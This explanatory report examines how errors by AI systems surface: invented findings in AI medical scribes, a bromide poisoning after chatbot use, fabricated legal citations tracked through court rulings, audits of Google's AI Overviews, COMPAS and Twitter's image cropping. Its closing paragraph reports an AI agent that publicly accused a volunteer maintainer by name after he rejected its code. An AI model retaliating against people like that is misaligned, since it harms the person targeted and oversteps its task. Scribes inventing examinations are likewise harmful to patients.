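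The 470 doctors in the study used the scribe in 50,123 encounters and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of those doctors, 415 never commented, while one submitted 151 comments. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine appears to come mainly from one specialist. The comments are good evidence that these errors happen, but they can't show how often they happen or whether the scribe does worse in sleep clinics.

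In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the error rate directly. They ran 142 test consultations, most of them recordings from existing research collections, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate error that the first model had rated important, and a third model broke ties. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% after the researchers excluded invented names and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented.

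Some of the errors would be hard for a later reader to detect. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still included one, with a description of the patient's rash.

The 31.3% depends heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidates that passed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. A physician on the team, who didn't know which findings had been verified, upheld 20 of the 21 that had, but also judged all nine rejected candidates to be real errors. The strict count may therefore be too low, although the physician accepted 29 of the 30 items, so this review was not a demanding test of the count.

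The gap between these error rates and the number of comments is still large. If live notes contained important errors at only a tenth of the rate in the test, 50,123 encounters would produce about 1,570 faulty notes, more than three times as many as the doctors commented on. Fox and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Doctors seem to find far more errors when asked about each note than when they have to volunteer a comment.

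Many errors probably go unreported because the doctor corrects the note and moves on. The framework Dai and colleagues proposed for pooling individual reports would collect the scribe's draft, the doctor's edits and any comments. That would capture corrections nobody reported, though someone would still have to separate them from changes of style.

Clinicians' comments can lead to fixes when the people who run a tool read them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analyses 107 comments on an AI tool inside a patient-record system. After an update in November 2024, clinicians almost stopped complaining about notes that attributed words to the wrong speaker or gave too little detail about the treatment plan. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30% in December. The sample is small, and the share may have fallen partly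 because clinicians grew tired of reporting, but the timing is consistent with the update having reduced errors.

### Whether clinicians defer to the software

A common objection to relying on clinicians is that they may trust the software and stop checking it, and there is good evidence that this happens. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave physicians who had taken a course on AI a set of written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice came without the deliberate errors.

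The physicians in that trial worked only from written cases, while hospital doctors can examine the patient and order tests. In the Houston emergency departments, 3,180 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis never triggered an alert, but doctors did not take the absence of an alert as reassurance and treated them anyway.

Sepsis alerts are also wrong so often that staff may learn to dismiss them, including the correct ones. With fluent AI-written consultation notes, the risk is that doctors accept errors, because an invented examination reads just like a real one and a tired doctor can sign the note without noticing.

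Deference is therefore a serious weakness when finding an error depends on someone noticing it during a busy shift. It matters much less when researchers compare a model's output with patients' records, because they can count errors that every doctor missed. Deference can still distort those results if doctors' responses to alerts help to define who had the disease, which is why the silent test at Tufts is useful.

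### Patients harmed by chatbot advice

Sometimes a clinician's first sign of an AI failure is a sick patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors held him involuntarily.

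A blood test showed too much chloride, but other results didn't fit. Bromide registers as chloride on some laboratory machines, and after consulting poison control, the doctors suspected bromide poisoning. This was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

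As the patient improved, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, and they thought this probably referred to uses such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the answer included bromide and mentioned that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

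The poisoning is well established, and the doctors' test shows that the model could give an answer dangerous to someone planning a diet. The case can't show exactly what ChatGPT told the man, or whether he would have tried bromide without it. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. One poisoning among so many users can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many other cases went unrecognised. The doctors tested ChatGPT 3.5, so their result doesn't show how current models would answer.

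Later coverage left out some of this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* said the chatbot had suggested replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which the doctors could not establish.

Cause is even harder to establish in psychiatric cases. Doctors can test for bromide poisoning by measuring a patient's bromide level, but they have no similar test for the effect of a conversation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear to what extent chatbots bring on new psychosis or worsen an existing illness.

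Case reports are useful mainly as warnings. Other doctors learn from them what to ask about, researchers get something to test, and a cluster of similar reports can justify a proper study. But case reports take time to publish. By the time this one appeared in August 2025, OpenAI had replaced the models the doctors believed the man had used, ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

### Reporting to the FDA

A US clinician who suspects that a medical device is faulty can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through MedWatch, the agency's reporting programme. On the form, the clinician describes what happened and what the outcome was, and identifies the product, including its maker and model or serial number. The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, which also holds reports from manufacturers and hospitals.

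The format suits a broken pump better than a model that has become less accurate. A pump fails at a particular moment, whereas each of the 1,709 sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan would have looked like an ordinary case of sepsis. Software can also change while its name stays the same. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three AI scribes they tested, so a doctor reporting an error might be unable to say which version made it.

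Studies of MAUDE have found that its reports on AI devices often lack enough detail to be useful. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases, but another 148 reports gave too little information to tell. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so a rise in reports may reflect more failures, more users or greater willingness to report.

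Many of the AI systems that clinicians encounter may not count as medical devices. Dai, Huang and colleagues describe the status of AI scribes as ambiguous. A general chatbot's status depends largely on its intended use, because US law defines a medical device partly as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such a disclaimer does not settle the question, since the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. In practice, though, general chatbots mostly remain outside the device rules, including the requirement that manufacturers report injuries, even when millions of people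 use them for medical advice.

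## What lawyers and courts find

Courts have produced an unusually full public record of AI errors because a lawyer who discovers that the other side has cited an invented case has a strong incentive to tell the judge. A doctor who spots an error in an AI scribe's note, by contrast, can correct it without telling anyone. The courts' record includes only errors that people put into court papers.

Lawyers in countries such as the United States and Britain argue from precedent, so their filings cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The opposing party pays a lawyer who stands to gain from finding a fake one, and a judge then rules on the matter, usually in a public document. Fake citations are comparatively easy to track, as Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* points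 out, although AI has also misled journalists, software developers and government consultants.

### Mata v. Avianca

Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made the problem famous. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, describes what happened. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. His lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to prepare their reply. It cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

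Avianca's lawyers and the court both challenged the citations. The plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and they contained more false citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

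The way the lawyers used the model probably contributed. According to LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023), they had asked it to build an argument for their side instead of asking what the law was, and it made up law because no real law supported the argument. General chatbots of the period also did badly when asked directly, giving false answers to between 58% and 82% of legal queries in an earlier Stanford test, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024).

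Castel punished the lawyers largely for what they did after the challenge, and later courts have reasoned the same way. In Fletcher v. Experian (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, a filing no longer cited the fake cases but still made the legal claims they were meant to support. The court called this a coverup, and the penalties and fees came to $110,204. The size of a sanction therefore doesn't reliably indicate how badly the software performed.

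### Who gets caught

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether invented citations were a real problem. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out mere accusations by an opponent and does not try to track all false citations, which lawyers occasionally made long before ChatGPT by citing cases that didn't exist.

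The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the people caught in the United States are representing themselves. When Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected cases also includes more involving people without lawyers (64) than lawyers (18), according to the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

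*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examines the law firms involved in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%.

These figures cover only the lawyers who get caught, so they don't show who is most careless. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to cite an invented case. Their opponents may also have more time to check citations. Pfefferkorn attributes the pattern to heavy caseloads and little support, which give lawyers in small practices the most to gain from a tool that promises to save time. That is plausible, but testing it would require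 knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

### What the count leaves out

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are across all courts. Stanford HAI links to a partial estimate from November 2026. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed that year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. If AI use is nearly that common elsewhere, a few thousand cases worldwide would be a tiny share of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

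The count also depends on how many filings with invented material courts catch and write about. Charlotin has logged 376 cases from the third quarter of 2026. That would imply about 750 such filings if courts caught and wrote about half of them, or 18,800 if they caught and wrote about one in fifty. Nothing in the database helps to choose between these figures. A University of North Carolina librarian found it "somewhat chilling" that the record contains only people who got caught and whose court reported it (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

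Opponents and judges can also fail to catch errors. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reports on a dispute in which both sides had used AI to argue. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that some judges' own orders are among the documented cases. If neither party has a lawyer, the judge and court staff may be the only people able to check a citation.

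A search will show that a case was invented, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Demir counts 933 matters with this second kind of error among 2,203 in Charlotin's database. The true proportion is probably higher, because these errors are easier to miss.

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, but part of it may be temporary. In the spring he told Scientific American that the numbers had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. The first quarter's total is now well above that, presumably because he keeps finding older decisions, and the totals for the most recent quarters will probably rise too. The count would also fall if models stopped inventing cases but kept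 misdescribing real ones, because opponents are less likely to notice that kind of error.

A controlled test avoids some of these problems. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The test ended before the 2026 decline began, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation of that decline, but the results are a reason not to assume that each new model will be better than the last.

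### Whether the findings reach developers

Court rulings are public, but they aren't written to help diagnose software errors. The judge needs to know whether the lawyer checked the citation, not what the lawyer typed, which version of the software replied or whether the error can be reproduced. Rulings often don't identify the product. Only 117 of Vaquill AI's 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis's AI tools. In Fletcher, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court did not determine which one had produced the errors.

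Some rulings identify a specific product. In United States v. Farris (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." The lawyer appears to have used the tool after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, so the version was probably fairly recent. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name the legal products they say were involved. These lawyers have a motive to shift blame, but their explanations at least give the vendor something to investigate.

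The clearest product changes are in the databases that lawyers search. Castel had attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his ruling in Mata. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links that led to other fake cases. The North Carolina librarian had spent the evening refreshing both sites, and emailed contacts at the companies the next morning. Within days both companies had removed the text, added a disclaimer and replaced the opinion with an image, though the librarian doubts that the emails had much to do with it.

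Both services now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented citations, and Lexis plans to show readers which citations are suspect and why. Only one other court has since cited Varghese, and it did so as an example of the danger. These changes stop fake cases from spreading through legal databases, but they don't make AI tools less likely to invent new ones.

Vendors have also changed what they promise. Charlotin compared old and new versions of their websites for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". At the same web address, the title now says "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free", and the opening paragraph that repeated the claim is gone. Thomson Reuters once said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.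 By January 2026, it was advising courts on "minimizing and managing" them in *Responsible AI use for courts*.

Charlotin found less exaggeration than he had expected, and some companies had been careful from the start. The legal AI company Harvey published its own error rate and a benchmark in 2024. But more modest advertising is weak evidence of a better product, and Charlotin doesn't claim that court rulings caused the changes. He uses a 2024 Stanford study as the dividing line because vendors could no longer easily believe the problem was solved after it was published.

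### Testing the products directly

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2024) tested legal AI tools that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of legal documents and a language model then writes an answer using the results. The researchers wrote more than 200 questions and registered their plan in advance. Some questions were about legal doctrine or recent changes in the law, and others contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

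Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of queries, compared with 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Searching a database reduced hallucinations, but the search could miss the right case or return one that no longer applied. The model could also repeat a false premise in the question. One question was based on the error that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but one tool's answer repeated the error and gave her views on international copyright as the reason for her dissent.

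The first version of the study, released on 23 May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law, the product tested, was the wrong one for this kind of research. The researchers replied that the company had turned down their requests to test the right one. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and in the update of 30 May, Westlaw's tool did about twice as badly as Practical Law's. Charlotin notes that the vendors pushed back but could not dispute the main finding, that their products sometimes hallucinated.

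Within a week, this planned test had named the products, given an error rate for each and drawn a response from a vendor, which has been hard to do through scattered court rulings. It also found misused sources that a busy opponent might have missed. But the questions were meant to be challenging, so the error rates don't show how often the tools fail in ordinary work. The rates are also out of date. Charlotin calls people who still cite them against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because the tools are now much better.

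Newer tests support him only in part. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without such a search, did better legal analysis but introduced made-up material. In an October 2025 report by the testing company Vals AI, legal products answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, while ChatGPT with web search scored 80% and human lawyers scored 69%.

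The Vals figures can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved, because Vals tested three other legal tools and an inaccurate answer in its report isn't necessarily a hallucination. Still, the human score is a reminder that a tool can make many errors and do no worse than the person it replaces.

Demir's test, from October 2026, comes closer to what went wrong in Mata. He gave models passages from real judgments with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 items, the list didn't include the right description, so the correct answer was "none". Six general language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were inexpensive models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. Another type of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of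 writing text, picked a wrong description in as few as 30%. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right description was available. For a lawyer, the extra search caused by an unnecessary "none" is less serious than a wrong description, which can end up in a filing.

### Lawyer or vendor

The case for holding the lawyer responsible is strong. The lawyer signs the filing, can look up every citation before submitting it, and by now has had ample warning. Even when Thomson Reuters made its early claim to avoid hallucinations, it advised checking the sources. Pfefferkorn agrees that the attorney is ultimately responsible. If courts excused lawyers for relying on software, opposing lawyers and judges would have to check the citations. They already do too much of this, and their clients and the public pay for the time.

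Courts and regulators have mostly acted on this view. In May 2026, Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Texas and California have proposed similar requirements.

The objection to these rules is that they don't cover vendors. Pfefferkorn also argues that companies must not oversell their tools or hide the tools' shortcomings. One lawyer told a court that he had relied on LexisNexis's explicit assurance of citation accuracy, and he quoted the post whose title the company later changed. The court fined him $3,500. Another lawyer said that a company called Eve had assured her firm in training sessions that it had safeguards to minimise hallucinations.

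Lawyers also need to know how often an AI tool is wrong, which only testing can show. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, how much checking is necessary depends on the tool and the task, and that is hard to judge without an error rate. Stanford HAI pointed out in 2024 that the vendors it studied had published no evaluation results. A lawyer can check everything, but that gives up much of the time the product was supposed to save.

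These views conflict less than they seem to. A court can rightly punish a lawyer for filing an invented case without fixing the fault in the software, because the vendor is not before the court. Sanctions could still put pressure on vendors if frightened lawyers demanded better products. Ho has urged law firms to use their purchasing power to make vendors publish benchmarks, according to Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse. A large firm might be able to insist on that. People without lawyers, who appear most often in Charlotin's database, have no such leverage. They often can't afford a legal database to check a chatbot's answers, and many don't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

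## What journalists, hobbyists and other users find

Journalists can ask experts to check a chatbot's doubtful answers, which other users often can't do. A newsroom test of an AI product usually starts with a tip, perhaps from a charity that has seen worrying answers. Reporters choose questions the public might ask and save the outputs, ideally with the date and exact wording, because the same search can produce a different answer seconds later. They ask specialists to judge the answers, send the examples to the company for comment, and then publish.

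### The Guardian's test of AI Overviews

Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary Google search results. AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). After charities and health professionals raised concerns, the Guardian tried a range of health searches and published the results on 2 January 2026.

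One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following the advice could leave a patient too unwell for treatment, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. People with this cancer often struggle to keep their weight up, and they need the calories to get through surgery or chemotherapy.

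Another search was for the normal range of liver blood test results. The overview listed many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts told the Guardian that someone with serious liver disease might read the numbers, conclude that their results were fine and put off follow-up care. A third overview contained the false claim that a pap test screens for vaginal cancer. The test screens for cervical cancer.

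Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, which made the full context hard to assess. It said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. That statement doesn't specify how many of the answers the clinicians thought were wrong. Google also defended the pancreatic cancer answer, telling Tom's Guide that the overview cited reputable sources such as Johns Hopkins University and went into more detail about different types of fatty food, and that the right advice on fat depends on the patient.

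Google's defence was mostly about where the answer came from, and it has a point. Pancreatic cancer can make fat hard to digest, and some hospitals suggest limiting it. But Jewell was judging what a patient would do after reading the answer, and even an accurate summary of a hospital's page can mislead a patient to whom the advice doesn't apply.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal range for liver blood tests and for liver function tests (LFTs). Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed two days later that they were gone. But the Guardian could still get an overview by typing "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) concluded that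 Google had dealt only with the phrases the newspaper had flagged.

That may have been true only briefly. According to Storyboard18, none of the reworded searches produced an overview when checked a few hours after the Guardian's follow-up, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In several cases the top result was now the Guardian's article. Tom's Guide still got an overview when it searched for vaginal cancer symptoms, but it described pap tests correctly. Google says it doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell whether it blocked a list of phrases or changed something more general.

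### What hand-picked examples can prove

The Guardian's examples show that AI Overviews could give these answers. That is enough to justify fixing the liver and pap test answers, whatever the error rate. The examples can't show how common such answers are, because readers don't know how many searches produced nothing worth reporting. If 1% of health overviews were seriously wrong, a reporter who tried 300 unrelated searches would find three bad ones on average. If 20% were wrong, 15 searches would produce the same number on average. Google told Gizmodo that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate, and that could be true even if the Guardian was right about every example.

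To measure the failure rate, researchers need a large set of questions chosen before they see the answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 96.4% of them produced an overview. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians write a marking scheme for each question. For 2,065 of the overviews, the scheme named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The researchers found that 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim.

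The 22.2% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of all health overviews are harmful, because HealthBench questions are longer than most searches and the figure covers only cases where a physician had foreseen a particular mistake. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the overviews, though it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other. On emergency questions, 94.9% of overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

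The result also depends heavily on what the markers look for. When they checked only whether an overview was free of factual errors, 93.4% passed. But where the marking scheme also listed a specific claim to avoid, 28% of the overviews that passed this general check made that claim. A company's reviewers who check whether an answer is broadly accurate could therefore approve many answers that a specialist would reject.

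Agnoli and colleagues also found a weakness in Google's argument about sources. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements the researchers could check. Overviews that were better supported by their sources were no more accurate and complete (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. A link to a reputable hospital is therefore poor evidence that an overview's advice is right.

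Google also said that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but they do this more reliably for emergencies than for everyday questions. Hu and colleagues had examined results for 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, and found medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, in 11% of overviews. In a later Guardian report, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused the company of playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

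Newsrooms can commission large tests too. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to check Google's AI Overviews for 4,326 searches, once in October 2025 and again in February 2026 after Google had upgraded the model. The share with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google said the study had "serious holes" because its questions, from a test called SimpleQA, contain some errors and don't resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair, because SimpleQA was built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The 9% error rate therefore probably overstates how often ordinary searches fail. The Decoder applied that rate to all of Google's traffic to estimate that there are millions of wrong answers an hour.

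Oumi's account also shows how awkward such testing is for outsiders. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Google blocks automated searches, so Oumi used software that hid the signs of automation. Oumi also couldn't see what text Google had given the model. It could fully assess 1,609 overviews from the newer model, and describes checking a sample of 25 by hand. Google could run the same test on its own searches without these obstacles.

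A person working alone can repeat a search to see whether a bad answer was a fluke. After AI Overviews reached France in July 2026, Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, tested health searches, including one for books on Lyme disease. All 24 overviews recommended a book by a doctor whose view of chronic Lyme disease is rejected by 24 medical societies, and none included a warning. These results don't give an error rate for health searches in general, but they are much better evidence than one screenshot that the problem recurs.

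### ProPublica and COMPAS

Some failures don't appear in any individual output. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which tested whether the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants.

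ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them with criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. The resulting file, which *Predicting Crime* reanalyses, covers 7,214 defendants. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
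|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk scoring software had similar overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, but its errors for the two groups went in opposite directions. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Only 20% of the people the software expected to commit a violent crime went on to do so, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

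Northpointe disputed the analysis. Its researchers argued that a judge sees the score and needs to know what it means, so the right measure is predictive value, the share of defendants scored as higher-risk who go on to reoffend. That share was about the same for both racial groups. ProPublica used the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend who had been scored as higher-risk. No judge can identify those people in advance, but a person who stays in jail because of a wrong score has good reason to care about that rate.

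Later in 2016, two groups of researchers proved that no risk score could have satisfied both sides in general. Alexandra Chouldechova's version needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. The software correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

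FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If p differs between two groups, the groups can't have the same PPV, FNR and FPR unless the predictions are perfect or the software never flags a reoffender. If PPV were 60% and FNR 35% in both of Broward's groups, then with the reoffending rates in the table, FPR would still be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that haven't been divided into high and low.

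The proof doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and Northpointe had in effect chosen before any court or legislature debated it. The proof also takes the reoffending rates as given, but ProPublica and Northpointe both had to rely on police records. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in rates is an error.

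ProPublica published its data, which let others find a mistake in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that, among people assessed too recently for the two-year file, the reporters had kept some who reoffended but left out those who had not. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The mistake had more effect on predictive values, the measure that Northpointe preferred.

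ProPublica could measure these rates because it obtained both the scores and the outcomes under Florida's public records laws. Nobody outside Google has comparable data on people who follow an AI Overview's advice.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

Users can build on each other's observations even without a newsroom's experts or court records. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing and describe four stages: someone notices a problem while using a system, they tell others about it, people suggest and test explanations, and in some cases the company makes a change.

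One example is the software Twitter used in 2020 to crop large photos to fit its previews. A model trained on records of where people look gave each point in a photo a score, and the software built the crop around the highest-scoring point. A tiny difference between two faces' scores could therefore decide which face appeared.

In September, Colin Madland, a Canadian academic, posted on Twitter that Zoom's virtual background kept erasing a Black colleague's head during calls. When he included screenshots of the problem, Twitter's preview on his phone showed only Madland, who is white. His posts spread quickly.

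Other users began testing the preview. Tony Arcieri, a programmer, made tall images with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. People swapped the politicians' ties and tried cartoon characters and dogs. Vinay Prabhu, a machine learning researcher, tested a larger set of 92 images, and the crop showed the Black face in 52 and the white face in 40.

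Twitter said it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before release and found none, but accepted that it had more analysis to do. In May 2021 its researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra published a larger test. The crop departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people when they paired photos of white and Black people, and by 8% in favour of women when they paired photos of women and men. By then Twitter had begun showing standard-shaped photos uncropped on phones, because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. It later ran a bounty competition for other flaws in the same algorithm.

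The users were right that the crop favoured white faces, which Twitter's earlier testing had missed. But the McConnell and Obama pictures made the bias look nearly absolute, when it was small on average. The posts that spread were mostly about race, although the gap between women and men was twice as large. Users noticed the problem and got Twitter to look again, but measuring it took a controlled set of photos.

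Dai and colleagues see similar strengths in users' posts about GPT-4o's sycophancy. Users bring their own cultural background and knowledge of a particular task, so they can test a system in ways its developer wouldn't have thought of.

### A software volunteer and an AI agent

Users increasingly meet AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and editing files. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts, rejected a code change that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him by name of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) rated the evidence of misbehaviour in this case more highly than in any other they found.

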